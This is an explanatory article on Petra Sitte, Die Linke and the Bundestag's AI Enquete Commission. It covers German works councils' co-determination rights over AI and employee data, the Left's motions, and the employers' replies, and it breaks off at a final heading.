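# Petra Sitte and Die Linke on AI, work and workers' co-determination

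## Petra Sitte, the AI commission and the rights of German works councils

Petra Sitte is a German politician of Die Linke (the Left), a socialist party. She represented it in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from 2005 to 2025, and spoke for it when the Bundestag debated the report of its Enquete Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which worked from 2018 to 2020. An Enquete commission is a body of members of parliament and outside experts that studies a subject and recommends action but cannot pass laws.

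The Left's central demand on AI at work was that works councils (Betriebsräte), which employees in German workplaces elect to represent them to their employer, should have a binding say over AI systems. The party also wanted employees to share in the gains from these systems. The Works Constitution Act (Betriebsverfassungsgesetz, BetrVG) already sets out in detail what works councils have a right to know, discuss and decide. The argument about AI is largely about which of these rights should apply to it.

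### Sitte's work in parliament

Sitte was born in Dresden in 1960. She studied economics at the Martin Luther University of Halle-Wittenberg and took her doctorate there in 1987. She sat in the state parliament of Saxony-Anhalt from 1990 until she moved to the Bundestag in 2005. There she worked on research and digital policy rather than labour law. She served on the research and digital policy committees and was a deputy chair of the Left's parliamentary group.

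Much of her work on AI was in committee. She was the Left's rapporteur, the member who reports on a motion for her group, when the far-right AfD proposed a central national AI campus. The research committee responded to that motion in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2021). She was also rapporteur for another AI motion that year, and signed the committee's report on it (Steier, Röspel and colleagues) with one member from each of the other five groups.

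She later led a Left motion on the European Union's AI Act, titled "Regulate artificial intelligence sustainably and in a socially just way". The motion was on the digital committee's agenda in November 2023, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung vom 8. November 2023* (2023), an extract from the minutes. Sitte and Anke Domscheit-Berg were then the Left's two full members of that committee.

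Sitte did not stand in the federal election of February 2025, and she left the Bundestag when the new parliament first met that March. The Left's proposals there since then are the work of others.

### The commission and how it worked

The Bundestag set up the commission on 26 June 2018 to examine how AI affects society, the economy and the environment, and to draft recommendations for lawmakers. The Social Democrats' parliamentary group announced its choice of experts in *SPD stellt Sachverständige für Enquete Kommission "Künstliche Intelligenz" vor* (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, 2018), and said the first meeting was due on 27 September. The parliamentary groups name the experts on an Enquete commission, so the experts are not a neutral panel independent of the politicians.

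The commission had 19 members of parliament and 19 experts. It and its working groups met 94 times, according to Schröder and Röspel (2020), who compiled extracts from the final report for trade unionists. Both had sat on the commission, Lothar Schröder as an expert and René Röspel as a member of parliament for the Social Democrats (SPD). Schröder had been on the board of the services union ver.di until 2019.

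Most of the detailed drafting took place in six project groups:

1. business
2. government
3. health
4. work, education and research
5. mobility
6. media

Each of the six parliamentary groups chaired one project group. The project groups reviewed their fields and wrote recommendations, and the full commission then gathered the topics common to all of them, such as data and law, in a general part. According to the Bundestag's (2020) official English summary, the pandemic moved meetings to video and forced the commission to drop its planned focus groups and a trip to Russia and Finland. In spring 2020 the commission opened an online platform where citizens could discuss AI with its members.

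The members chose not to settle on a definition of AI. They concentrated on learning systems, meaning software that adjusts how it works as it trains on data, and on uses that already existed or looked realistic within a few years. Their report came out two years before chatbots such as ChatGPT spread.

The report appeared on 28 October 2020 as Bundestag paper 19/23700 and runs to about 800 pages. Members who disagreed with a passage could attach a dissenting opinion (Sondervotum), and the report contains 71 of these and six replies to them. Hoffmann (2020) reported in *Nicht besonders clever*, written for the weekly Jungle World, that nearly all the parliamentary groups voted for the report as a whole, while the Left abstained.

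None of this bound the government. In a parliamentary question about the commission's early recommendations, the Greens argued that such a commission has an effect only if the government takes up its recommendations, examines them and carries them out promptly where it can. The Bundesregierung answered the question in *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*.

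### The Left's people, and who dealt with work

The Left held 69 of 709 seats in the Bundestag elected in 2017 and was in opposition. Five of its members of parliament sat in the project groups: Sitte, Domscheit-Berg and Jessica Tatti as full members, and Achim Kessler and Andreas Wagner as deputy members. The party's experts were Florian Butollo, a sociologist of work, and Katharina Zweig, a computer scientist. *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, the Bundestag's staffing list of 12 June 2020, shows who sat in each group.

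| Project group | Full member for the Left | Deputy |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Tatti | Butollo |
| Government | Domscheit-Berg (chair) | Zweig |
| Health | Sitte | Kessler |
| Work, education and research | Tatti | Butollo |
| Mobility | Domscheit-Berg | Wagner |
| Media | Sitte | Zweig |

Tatti sat in the group that dealt with work, with Butollo as her deputy, and the two also covered business. Sitte was not in the work group, so the detailed positions on works councils probably came more from Tatti and Butollo than from Sitte, who spoke for the parliamentary group as a whole.

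The work group met from October 2019 to June 2020 under Röspel's chairmanship. Tatti held one of its 13 full seats, so the Left needed votes from other parties to pass anything. The Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and their experts held five seats, including that of Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom, the association of the German digital industry. The SPD had three, one of them held by the trade unionist Schröder. In the interim summary that the Bundestag published in September 2020, a majority of the group favoured effective co-determination from the moment a company sets the goals of an AI system.

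The division of labour was the same when the commission presented its results to the public on 28 September 2020. The programme, the Bundestag's *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020), lists Butollo on the panel about business and work, next to Dehmel and Sebastian Wieczorek of the software company SAP. Sitte summed up for the Left afterwards.

Tatti quit the Left in October 2023 with nine other members of parliament around Sahra Wagenknecht, and joined the party they founded in January 2024, the Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht (BSW). The Left lost its status as a full parliamentary group as a result. What Tatti wrote or said in the commission represents the Left's position, but her statements from 2024 onwards do not.

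### What a works council can demand

Employees can elect a works council in any private workplace with at least five permanent staff. Many smaller firms have none, and public authorities have staff councils under separate laws. A works council is legally distinct from a trade union, and the Works Constitution Act bars it from calling a strike. Its influence depends on its rights under the Act, which vary greatly in strength.

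Suppose a mail-order company plans to buy call-centre software that will distribute incoming calls, suggest answers and score each employee's conversations.

Under section 90 of the Act, the company must tell the works council about planned technical equipment and working procedures in good time and hand over the necessary documents. Section 80 also requires the company to supply whatever information the council needs for its tasks. If the company withholds this information, the council can go to the labour court, and the authorities can fine the employer up to €10,000 for withholding what section 90 requires. The council cannot stop the purchase merely because it objects to what it learns.

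Even this first right can be hard to use. Köhne, von Richthofen and Send (2023), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und betriebliche Mitbestimmung*, report on a workshop they held in January 2022 with 26 works council members and trade unionists. The participants often could not tell whether a product contained AI or where in the company it was running. They complained that employers and manufacturers disclosed too little, and some used data protection or workplace safety rules to get at the information. In some companies the people in charge of the project were based abroad, for instance in the United States, and understood little about German procedures. Most participants belonged to an AI network of the metalworkers' union IG Metall, so they were probably better prepared than the average works council member.

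**Consultation.** The company must also discuss the plan and its effects on staff with the works council, early enough for the council's objections to influence the plan. It would have to listen if the call-centre employees said that the suggested answers are often wrong, or that the software leaves them no pause between calls. If the two sides still disagree, the company decides alone, with a narrow exception in section 91. If a change plainly contradicts established knowledge about humane working conditions and puts a particular strain on employees, the works council can demand a remedy and get a binding ruling on it.

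Section 87 lists the matters subject to compulsory co-determination. The employer may not act on them without the works council's agreement or a ruling from a conciliation board (Einigungsstelle), except where a statute or collective agreement already settles the question. They include the start and end of the working day, overtime, leave schedules, the principles of pay, health protection and, under section 87(1) no. 6, the introduction and use of technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

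In the call centre this covers the scoring of conversations. The employer and the works council would normally settle this in a works agreement (Betriebsvereinbarung), a written contract that binds the employer and applies directly to the staff. It could limit which data the software stores, who sees the scores and whether a manager may use them in a warning or a dismissal. Systems that keep changing after they are introduced are hard to regulate this way. Participants in the workshop by Köhne and colleagues preferred agreements that set out how to review the system over agreements that fix its technical details.

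If the company starts the scoring without an agreement, the works council can ask the labour court to order it to stop. This gives the council a good deal of bargaining power even before anyone calls a conciliation board, because a company that wants to start soon has a reason to settle.

In most matters under section 87, the works council has a right of initiative. It can propose a rule of its own as well as respond to the employer's plans, and if the employer refuses, it can take the proposal to the conciliation board. The call-centre council could, for example, draft new shift times and force a decision on them. The right is narrower for training. If the employer's measures change jobs so much that employees' skills no longer suffice, the works council can insist on training in the company, and the board decides if the two sides cannot agree. The works council has no general right to make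 a company buy a system or give one up.

One project can involve several of these rights at once. If the software fundamentally changes how a company with more than 20 employees operates, the employer must also negotiate with the works council over whether, when and how to make the change. The employer keeps the final decision, but the works council can generally force a social plan, which compensates employees for disadvantages such as losing their job.

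### How a conciliation board decides

A conciliation board consists of a neutral chair, frequently a labour court judge, and an equal number of members from each side, often two or three. If the employer and works council cannot agree on the chair or the size of the board, the labour court decides. The court may refuse to set up a board only if the board would obviously have no jurisdiction, so an employer cannot easily block the procedure at this stage just by disputing that section 87 applies. The employer pays the board's costs.

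In matters of compulsory co-determination, either side can start the procedure alone. If the other side names no members or stays away, the chair and those present can decide without it. The board discusses the matter orally, and many disputes end in a compromise at this stage. Otherwise the board votes, at first without the chair. With three members on each side, this vote is likely to be tied. If it is, the board must deliberate again before a second vote, in which the chair takes part and usually decides the outcome.

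The ruling replaces the agreement the two sides failed to reach. The board must weigh the interests of the company against those of the employees concerned, and either side can challenge the ruling in the labour court within two weeks if it believes the board overstepped its discretion. Compulsory co-determination therefore gives the works council a right to a joint decision or an outside one, but not a veto. The works council can lose the board's vote, and the board may well allow the call centre to score conversations and only shorten how long it keeps the data.

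Outside these matters, a board can act only if both sides want it to. Its ruling then binds them only if both accept it, either in advance or afterwards. An employer who only has to consult the works council can therefore decline to take part and go ahead with the plan.

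## What the commission agreed on work and where the Left dissented

A majority of the project group on work supported giving works councils a larger role in AI projects. The interim summary that the Deutscher Bundestag published covers only the majority's position, because members could not attach dissenting opinions until the final report. In *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI*, the group's chairman, Röspel (2020), called the effects of AI on work and employment the central topic.

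### What the majority expected

Few German companies used AI when the group met. The group put the share at 6% in 2020, while another 22% said they were testing AI or planning to. It concluded that there was not yet a firm empirical account of AI's effects on work, so it reasoned largely from earlier waves of automation.

The majority held that in those earlier waves, new jobs had always more than made up for the ones that disappeared, although many tasks and skill requirements changed. It was less sure that this would happen again, because early studies suggested that AI would affect different activities, including cognitive work, which had been fairly hard to automate. New jobs might then not make up for the losses, or there might be a mismatch, with some people abruptly losing their jobs while companies elsewhere could not find skilled staff.

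In the jobs that remain, the majority expected AI to take over some dangerous, heavy and repetitive work and to help people with complex tasks. But it thought that helping employees could easily turn into restricting them. For example, software that suggests answers to call-centre staff can help new employees. If the company then expects everyone to follow the suggestions and take more calls per hour, the same software speeds up the work, tightens control over it and makes the knowledge of experienced colleagues less valuable.

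### What the majority recommended

The majority did not think parliament could write rules in advance for every use of AI, because the technology changes too fast and has too many purposes. It wanted lawmakers to set the main conditions and to enable others, closer to the workplace, to work out the details. This is a practical argument for co-determination, and one can accept it without sharing the Left's view of the economy. The main recommendations were:

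- Employees and their representatives should help shape an AI system from the definition of its goals and its configuration onwards, and later its evaluation, operation and further development.
- They should have influence over the amount and intensity of work that results from the way people and machines interact.
- They should have a right of co-determination and initiative on further training.
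- They should have easy access to outside experts, at the expense of the employer or the public. The state should consider expanding publicly funded advice centres on technology.
- Humans should continue to decide on personnel matters.

The last point came with conditions on data. Employers should not feed automated personnel systems data that people cannot deliberately control, which seems to rule out scoring applicants on involuntary facial movements. They should tell the people concerned which kinds of data a system uses, for what purpose and by what logic. Suppliers and employers should make sure recruitment systems use good data and do not discriminate.

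The majority saw less need for change in health and safety law. Sascha Stowasser of the Institut für angewandte Arbeitswissenschaft, a research institute on work, told the group in January 2020 that the existing law was sufficient and that only the technical rules needed updating, for instance for data glasses and smartwatches. The group ran out of time to discuss social security in depth and suggested that another body take it up.

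These recommendations differ in strength. The majority named a specific kind of right only for training, where it called for a general right of initiative. This would have clearly extended the works council's existing right to insist on training, which applies only in certain cases. On the goals of a system and on workload, the majority asked for "effective" participation and for influence, which could mean compulsory co-determination or only earlier and better consultation. The open wording probably made it easier to find a majority.

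### Sitte's speech

The Bundestag debated the final report for an hour on the morning of 5 November 2020, and Sitte was the only speaker for the Left. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2020), the verbatim record, shows that she spoke about whose interests AI serves and who controls it, but did not mention works councils or co-determination.

Sitte argued that people pursue interests when they program and use AI, so society must be able to control these systems politically, which requires access to the algorithms. She said the Left had repeatedly had to press the commission to consider the common good, and that the majority had ultimately followed a "Standortlogik", which puts Germany's strength as a business location first. She described AI as a market worth billions and expected it to deepen existing social conflicts. Inequalities of power and wealth would widen, she said,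 if the economy kept to its ideology of unchecked growth.

She explained the disputes over work in the same way. She said it was no surprise that the potential for conflict had been especially high in the project groups on work and business. She rejected both the American and the Chinese models of AI, and named the surveillance of employees as a feature of the American one. She promised that the Left would campaign for stronger social security, but did not say which recommendations on works councils it considered too weak.

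Her other criticisms of the commission were more specific:

Sitte accused the majority of delaying public involvement for at least a year and a half, until results were already available. She wanted the public involved earlier because AI changes society as a whole. Anna Christmann of the Greens also said that the online consultation had come much too late, and Mario Brandenburg of the liberal FDP wished there had been more participation.

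Sitte wanted binding ethical standards and rules that become stricter as a system's risk rises, and said the commission should have worked on this more intensively. Elvan Korkmaz-Emre told the Bundestag that the SPD had also called for graded regulation in its own dissenting opinion.

The commission recommended the "Ächtung" of autonomous weapons, a term from international negotiations that roughly means outlawing them. Sitte found this far too vague and wanted the commission to demand an immediate ban from the government.

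The Left's demand for binding rights is easier to find in its labour law motions than in Sitte's speech. *Zukunft, mitbestimmt* (Ferschl, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a motion led by Susanne Ferschl and co-signed by Sitte, called for strong co-determination in the digital and ecological transformation of the economy. *Zwingende Mitbestimmungsrechte des Betriebsrats ausbauen* (Ince, Wissler and colleagues, 2026) asked for more compulsory rights, when Sitte was no longer in parliament.

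### Who spoke for works councils

In the debate it was the SPD, then in government with the Christian Democrats, that spoke for works councils. Daniela Kolbe, who had chaired the commission, recommended the report's proposals for better co-determination to the Bundestag's labour specialists. Röspel went further, saying the SPD wanted to expand and strengthen co-determination because people would trust AI only if they had a part in introducing it. Some of the Left's members applauded.

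Röspel also argued that looking only at the total number of jobs was not enough. If robots replace ten forklift drivers and twenty new jobs appear elsewhere, the total rises, but the ten drivers still need training and support. The AfD's Marc Jongen thought AI would inevitably destroy millions of jobs, and wanted tax relief and less bureaucracy for start-ups so that as many new jobs would arise in Germany.

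The Greens' two speakers did not mention co-determination, although their party had its own proposal on it. Beate Müller-Gemmeke had argued for that proposal in the Bundestag in January 2020, in a debate on the changing world of work that the Left had put on the agenda. She told the chamber that works councils had to be strong in the digital transformation (Müller-Gemmeke 2020, *Digitalisierung*), and the Greens' motion concentrated on that.

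The labour committee heard experts on this motion on 2 November 2020, three days before the debate on AI. The same hearing covered a motion by the Left to protect works councils from employers who oppose co-determination. In *Mitbestimmung 4.0*, a statement for the hearing, Stettes (2020) saw no need to change the Works Constitution Act. Stettes argued that neither the trend in how many workplaces have a works council nor the first evidence on co-determination in the digital transformation gave a reason to change it. This challenged the Left's demand more directly than anything its opponents said in the AI debate.

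### What the Christian Democrats and the FDP replied

Much of the reply to Sitte was about the Left's abstention. Stefan Sauer of the CDU/CSU complained that the Left and the AfD had contributed heavily to more than 90 pages of dissenting opinions, and said both had abandoned the common position of their own accord. That was not quite fair to the AfD, because its speaker, Peter Felser, said the party had voted for the report.

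Hansjörg Durz, also of the CDU/CSU, made the better case. Durz argued that an Enquete commission exists so that government and opposition can find a common course, and that the Left had taken part in good discussions. The Left was entitled to its dissenting opinions, but because it had set out its disagreements there, Durz could not see why it withheld its support from the report as a whole. The CDU/CSU had dissented on data policy, the FDP on regulation in advance and the Greens on social media, and all of them still voted for the report.

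Tatti, the Left's member in the work group, gave no speech but interrupted several times. She called out to Sauer that the Left was not obliged to agree with the others on everything. The dispute had no practical consequences, since the groups had already voted in the commission and the Bundestag only took note of the report.

The Christian Democrats wanted to judge each AI system by the context in which companies or authorities use it, and warned that too much regulation would weaken innovation and competitiveness. Marc Biadacz, a labour market specialist who had sat in the project group on work, saw AI as a huge opportunity for employment. Biadacz conceded that some jobs would go but said many new ones would arise, including for people without a degree, and pointed to MILLA, a learning platform the CDU/CSU was planning that would use AI to tailor courses to individual learners.

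Their position on data bears directly on the workplace. Nadine Schön wanted to move from collecting as little data as possible to handling data carefully, so that companies would have enough to build AI. Korkmaz-Emre objected that some dissenting opinions would remove two principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation: that organisations collect no more personal data than they need and use it only for a stated purpose. Both principles also limit what data employers may collect about staff, so weakening them would probably give works councils more to negotiate.

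Brandenburg put the liberal case against early regulation most clearly, arguing that Germany was not a leader in AI and comparing it to the last runner in a race who demands a speed limit for the others. Brandenburg also argued that most people had had too little contact with AI to judge it, and would learn to do so only by using it. Some members, Brandenburg said, had tried to load social problems and political wishes onto a technology, but AI was a tool and could not suddenly solve problems that humanity had built up over thousands of years.

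On that last point Brandenburg and Sitte were closer than they sounded, since neither believed that AI would settle conflicts older than AI itself. Brandenburg concluded that rules for AI are the wrong place to deal with these conflicts, while Sitte feared that AI would make them worse without political intervention. For the workplace, the disagreement is about whether AI changes the balance of power between employer and staff. There is a case for new rights if AI gives managers much more information and control than before, but the existing rights may well be enough if it is just another piece of software.

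### How much the unions got

Daniela Kluckert of the FDP regretted the Left's abstention all the more because the commission had, she said, adopted many of its demands. A scorecard by the trade unionist Schröder offers a rough check, although it measures the demands of ver.di and not those of the Left. Schröder compared 21 of the union's demands with the final report and judged that the commission had met 15, partly met four and left two unmet. The scores are Schröder's own opinion, as Schröder and Röspel make clear, and Schröder had helped to negotiate the text. These are the demands that bear most directly on work:

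| ver.di's demand | Schröder's score |
|---|---|
| AI must create more jobs than it destroys | Met |
| The gains from AI must benefit everyone | Met |
| AI must make work easier and better | Met |
| Machines must never give people orders | Met |
| Employees and their representatives must have a part in AI projects as early as possible | Met |
| Works councils must get support and advice | Met |
| Fair distribution of work | Partly met |
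| Stronger social insurance, with contributions from platform operators | Partly met |
| A legal right to lifelong further training | Partly met |
| A separate data protection law for employees | Partly met |
| State-funded part-time work for people in further training | Unmet |
| Encouragement and protection for whistleblowers | Unmet |

All six demands that failed concern work, and most would have required a new law or public money. The commission agreed more easily on principles.

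Schröder was also fairly generous in his scoring. He counted the report as meeting the demand for a ban on autonomous weapons, although Sitte had called its wording on the subject too vague. The score for jobs can only mean that the commission shared the goal, because the project group left open whether new jobs would make up for those lost.

The 21 demands include early involvement of employees and support and advice for works councils, but not compulsory co-determination over AI. A company could provide that involvement, support and advice and still overrule the works council.

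## Should works councils have a binding say over AI and employee data?

The Left wants works councils to have compulsory co-determination over AI at work and all processing of employee data. At present they have it mainly under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, which covers devices designed to monitor staff. Ferschl and colleagues argued in the reasoning for their April 2024 motion, which Sitte co-signed, that works councils can so far co-determine only when a system records behaviour or performance. How far the proposal would extend their current rights depends on what the courts count as monitoring.

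### What counts as monitoring

Since 1975, the Federal Labour Court has read "designed to monitor" broadly, to cover any device that is objectively suitable for monitoring, whether or not the employer intends to monitor anyone. Bitkom complained in *Öffentliche Anhörung des Bundestagsausschusses für Arbeit und Soziales zur betrieblichen Mitbestimmung* (2023) that even Microsoft Office falls under the provision, because an employer could read its usage logs.

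Much AI software already needs the works council's agreement, including most tools that staff use through company accounts. The labour lawyer Thomas Klebe favours wider rights, but he conceded in *Stellungnahme zum Antrag der Fraktion DIE LINKE* (2020) that case law already largely covered the Greens' demands for more co-determination on data where companies process the data by technical means. He saw a real gap only where companies process personal data in other ways, which would include paper files.

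The works council's say is limited even where no. 6 applies. Wedde (2020) pointed out in *Automatisierung im Personalmanagement* that companies are free to choose between alternative technical systems. A works council can negotiate over how a company uses a product's monitoring functions, but it cannot insist on a rival product that collects less data.

The Hamburg labour court set another limit on 16 January 2024, in one of the first German rulings on works councils and generative AI. A global manufacturer of medical technology had let its staff use ChatGPT through private accounts at their own expense, and had published guidelines on its intranet. According to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), the works council sought a temporary injunction against the use of AI and the guidelines.

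The court refused, finding no right of co-determination under the provisions on conduct at work, monitoring or health protection, as LexBlog reported. It saw no risk of surveillance because the staff used ChatGPT voluntarily and only through a browser, according to Bird & Bird's *Erstes Urteil zu Rechten des Betriebsrats bei Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz*. Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) explains that the ruling applies where the employer provides no AI infrastructure of its own. A company that gives its staff chatbot accounts could read the logs, so it would probably need the works council's agreement.

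Unofficial use of AI at work is common. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), by the trade union confederation DGB, cites a 2024 survey of about 9,800 employees. Among those who had increased their use of AI over the previous five years, only 48.6% said their employer had officially introduced the application they used most.

### What the 2021 Act added

The Works Council Modernisation Act (Betriebsrätemodernisierungsgesetz) of 2021 brought AI into the Works Constitution Act by name. It changed three provisions:

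- **Experts (section 80):** If a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, the law now presumes that it needs an outside expert.
- **Planning (section 90):** The employer's duty to inform and consult the works council now expressly includes the use of AI.
- **Selection guidelines (section 95):** Guidelines on whom to hire, transfer or dismiss need the works council's consent even if the employer uses AI to draw them up.

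The change on experts probably made the most practical difference. Previously, if an employer denied that the works council needed an expert, the council had to go to the labour court. Klebe noted that this often took so long that the matter had already settled itself. The council still has to agree with the employer on the expert and the fee. The other two changes mostly confirmed rights that works councils already had.

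The SPD had wanted the Act to go further. In *Betriebsräte*, Kolbe and Röspel (2021) welcomed it as a first step but said works councils should also be able to follow an AI system once it is in use and prevent discriminatory results. They blamed the CDU/CSU for blocking a right that would have covered the whole process. Ver.di made a similar complaint in conference slides published by Gelbe Hand, an anti-racism association close to the unions.

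In their 2024 motion, Ferschl and colleagues criticised the 2021 Act only on training, where they saw hardly any improvement. Their demand on AI goes well beyond the Act, which gave works councils no compulsory right over AI systems as such.

### What the Left's motions would change

The Left first made this demand in a 2023 motion, which Sitte also co-signed. The demand won some sympathy in the governing coalition. Frank Bsirske of the Greens told the Bundestag in April 2023 that the Works Constitution Act was not made for such deep structural change. Quinto (2023) quoted his speech in *Für eine Mitbestimmung der Zukunft*, a statement for the labour committee, which heard experts on the motion that September. Quinto is a ver.di official and spent many years on a works council at the fashion chain H&M.

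The 2024 version would add two sections to the Works Constitution Act.

Section 87a would give works councils compulsory co-determination on employee data protection at every stage from collection to use. The right would no longer depend on whether a system can monitor behaviour or performance. It would cover, for example, home addresses, family status and records that are not processed by machine.

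**Section 87c** would give works councils the same right over the introduction and use of AI. Ferschl and colleagues wanted works councils to take part from the planning stage, when a company sets the system's goals, models the task and chooses methods and data sources. They limited this early involvement to systems that could technically be used to monitor behaviour or performance.

This condition is almost the same as the test the Federal Labour Court already applies under no. 6, so Section 87c would cover hardly any new systems. It would still give works councils an earlier and wider say, because they could negotiate over what a system is for as well as how far it monitors people.

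If section 87c had covered every use of AI at work, the Hamburg works council could probably have demanded a say over the ChatGPT guidelines. With the condition, it would probably have lost again, because the employer could not monitor anyone through private accounts. The condition appears only in the reasoning, and the motion merely asks the government to draft a bill, so the drafters could leave the condition out.

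In May 2026, Ince and colleagues repeated the demand on behalf of the Left, without Sitte. They left out the section numbers and gave no separate reasons for this point, so the condition was missing too. They also asked for rights of initiative along with the wider compulsory rights.

A special right for AI requires somebody to decide what counts as AI, a drawback that the broad reading of no. 6 avoids. Quinto wanted the Act to define the term so that the courts would not spend years doing so. Even the Enquete commission had left it undefined. Employers and works councils would probably argue about whether a system counted as AI before they discussed the system itself.

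### How the rules would apply to a shift planner

A supermarket chain might want software that forecasts customer numbers, calculates the hours each task needs and draws up the shifts. Quinto described this kind of system in retail. Because shops can now track each item digitally, they can use data on goods to plan staffing, break work into small steps and leave little time between them.

| Question | Current law | The 2024 proposal |
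|---|---|---|
| Should the software shorten queues or save staff hours? | The company consults the works council, then decides | Needs agreement or a board ruling |
| Which data may the software use? | Needs agreement if the system could monitor staff | Needs agreement for all personal data, and for the AI's other data sources |
| May managers see how fast each cashier works? | Needs agreement | Needs agreement |
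| When do shifts begin and end? | Needs agreement | Needs agreement |
| How many people work on each shift? | The company consults the works council, then decides | Needs agreement, under a separate demand in the motion |

The works council already has considerable power, because it can refuse the shift times and the individual scores, and the chain cannot use the software properly without them. But it has no say over the aim of the system or the number of staff, which largely determine how hard people have to work.

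Under the monitoring condition, whether the works council has a say could depend on how the software is built. If one program does the forecasting and also records who worked when, it can monitor people, and the works council would have a say over its goals and methods. If the chain buys a separate forecasting program that contains only sales and delivery data, the condition is not met. The works council could then only discuss the forecast, even though the forecast sets the pace for everyone in the shop.

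### The employers' case and the replies

Bitkom argued that existing rights cover AI well enough, listing the provisions on information, experts, selection guidelines, training, conduct at work, monitoring and major changes to a business. But it wanted to restrict no. 6 to cases in which an employer actually uses data to monitor staff. At the very least, it wanted to exempt data that companies process to keep their IT secure, since data protection law obliges them to log who has access to what.

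These two positions do not fit together well. Existing rights cover so much AI largely because the courts read no. 6 broadly. If lawmakers narrowed it as Bitkom wished, works councils would lose their say over many systems, which would strengthen the case for a separate right over AI. The exemption for IT security is easier to defend, if employers may not later use the logs to judge staff.

The employers' confederation BDA objected mainly to cost and delay. In *Betriebliche Mitwirkung reformieren* (2023), it warned that more co-determination would create hurdles and hold up necessary change. It wanted deadlines for the existing procedures and a right for employers to act provisionally in urgent cases. Gesamtmetall, the federation of metal and electrical employers, had argued in its *Stellungnahme zu den Anträgen der Fraktion BÜNDNIS 90/DIE GRÜNEN* (2020) that constant updates made it almost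 impossible for either side to handle co-determination on technical devices properly. It proposed limiting the right to new systems and major changes.

Klebe also thought that changes in IT often overwhelmed both sides, but he concluded that works councils should be able to negotiate framework agreements. These would set basic rules, for instance on access rights and on making data anonymous, so that the two sides need not start again with every update. His position on updates is fairly close to Gesamtmetall's. The DGB now makes a proposal similar to Klebe's and wants works councils to be able to force such agreements.

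Klebe also argued that giving works councils an early say saves money, because a company that involves them late may have to redesign its system. This is plausible for software that a company develops or adapts itself, but less convincing for a standard product that it can switch on within days.

H&M has tried early involvement since 2022 under a collective agreement with ver.di. A committee with equal numbers from both sides assesses new technology before the company introduces it, including its effects on workload, health, working time and control over staff. Employees also give feedback from test shops. Quinto, who negotiated the agreement, considers it proof that early involvement works. It shows that a large retailer can operate under such a procedure, but H&M agreed to it, and a reluctant employer might cause delay at every stage.

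Employers also object on principle. Gesamtmetall argued that management alone is liable for its decisions and must therefore be free to organise the work. It considered compulsory co-determination on staffing levels unconstitutional. Writing for the unions' research foundation in *Stellungnahme des Hugo Sinzheimer Instituts für Arbeits- und Sozialrecht der Hans-Böckler-Stiftung*, Klengel (2023) replied that employees depend on their employer and should not be wholly subject to other people's decisions at work. The employers' objection is strongest against a say over a system's goals, which can amount to a say over business strategy, and much weaker against a say over personal data.

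The evidence is inconclusive. In statements for the same hearing, Klengel cited studies in which companies with co-determination did better on productivity, training and health, while Stettes called the changes the Left wanted empirically unfounded. Studies that compare companies with and without works councils cannot show what effect an additional right over AI would have.

Surveys show that few employees feel involved. In a ver.di survey of over 13,000 people in the information and communications industry, only 5% said they had substantial influence on how their employer introduced AI, and 52.6% reported more monitoring. In a survey of about 10,000 people in the industries covered by the union IGBCE, a third knew of a works agreement on AI in their company. Unions ran both surveys, and the DGB collected the figures. Companies may also fail to involve works councils that already have the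 right to be heard, and more rights would not necessarily fix that.

### Sitte's motion on the AI Act

Sitte approached the subject differently in the motion she led herself. In June 2023, Sitte, Domscheit-Berg and colleagues (2023), in *Künstliche Intelligenz nachhaltig und sozial gerecht regulieren*, asked the government to press for stricter rules in the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. They did not mention works councils. Their demands included:

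- a right to have a human review any automated or partly automated decision that seriously affects a person
- a comprehensible explanation of the decision, including what would have led to a better result
- access to the personal data behind it
- a ban on emotion recognition without exceptions
- checks by a public authority before high-risk systems reach the market

An applicant rejected by a system could use these rights without anyone's help, and so could employees in the many companies with no works council. According to figures Klebe cited for 2019, only 9% of workplaces had one, although these employed 41% of staff in western Germany and 36% in the east. But a person who contests a single decision cannot change the system that made it, whereas a works council can negotiate over the system for everyone. Sitte supported both approaches, which complement each other.

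Every other group voted against the motion in the digital committee on 8 November 2023, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023). The SPD nevertheless agreed with the demand for explanations. The CDU/CSU defended some uses of emotion recognition, such as a health project with autistic children. The FDP called the motion the epitome of hostility to technology.

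The EU's 2024 AI Act partly met some of these demands. It bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them.

### Banning AI that rates employees

In March 2026, the Left proposed in *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (Lemke, Bünger and colleagues, 2026) to ban AI that assigns tasks to employees according to their behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and rates their performance and behaviour. Sitte had no part in this motion.

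The wording closely follows the AI Act, which lists these uses as high-risk, together with AI for recruitment, promotion and dismissal. The Act permits them, but manufacturers must control risks and document how the system works, and employers must have competent people oversee it. Employers must also inform the staff concerned and their representatives before they start using the system, but they do not need their consent.

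Today, the company in the earlier call centre example could introduce AI that scores conversations if the works council agreed or the conciliation board ruled against the council. Under the ban, the company could not, even if the staff wanted the scores for training. The ban might also prohibit harmless uses, such as software that passes French-speaking callers to an employee who speaks French. But it would protect employees who have no works council, or one too weak to negotiate well.

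The digital committee recommended rejecting the motion on 10 June 2026. The CDU/CSU, the SPD and the AfD voted against the motion, and only the Greens sided with the Left. None of the statements in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) deals with the workplace ban. The SPD considered the motion obsolete because of a bill already before parliament and developments in the EU. The CDU/CSU praised the government's work on the "AI omnibus", a package of changes to the AI Act. Lemke and colleagues had opposed that package, partly because it would postpone the rules on high-risk systems.

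An opening clause allows member states to adopt rules on AI at work that are more favourable to employees, so Germany does not have to wait for the EU to change the Act. The DGB wants Germany to use the clause to strengthen co-determination.

### A law on employee data

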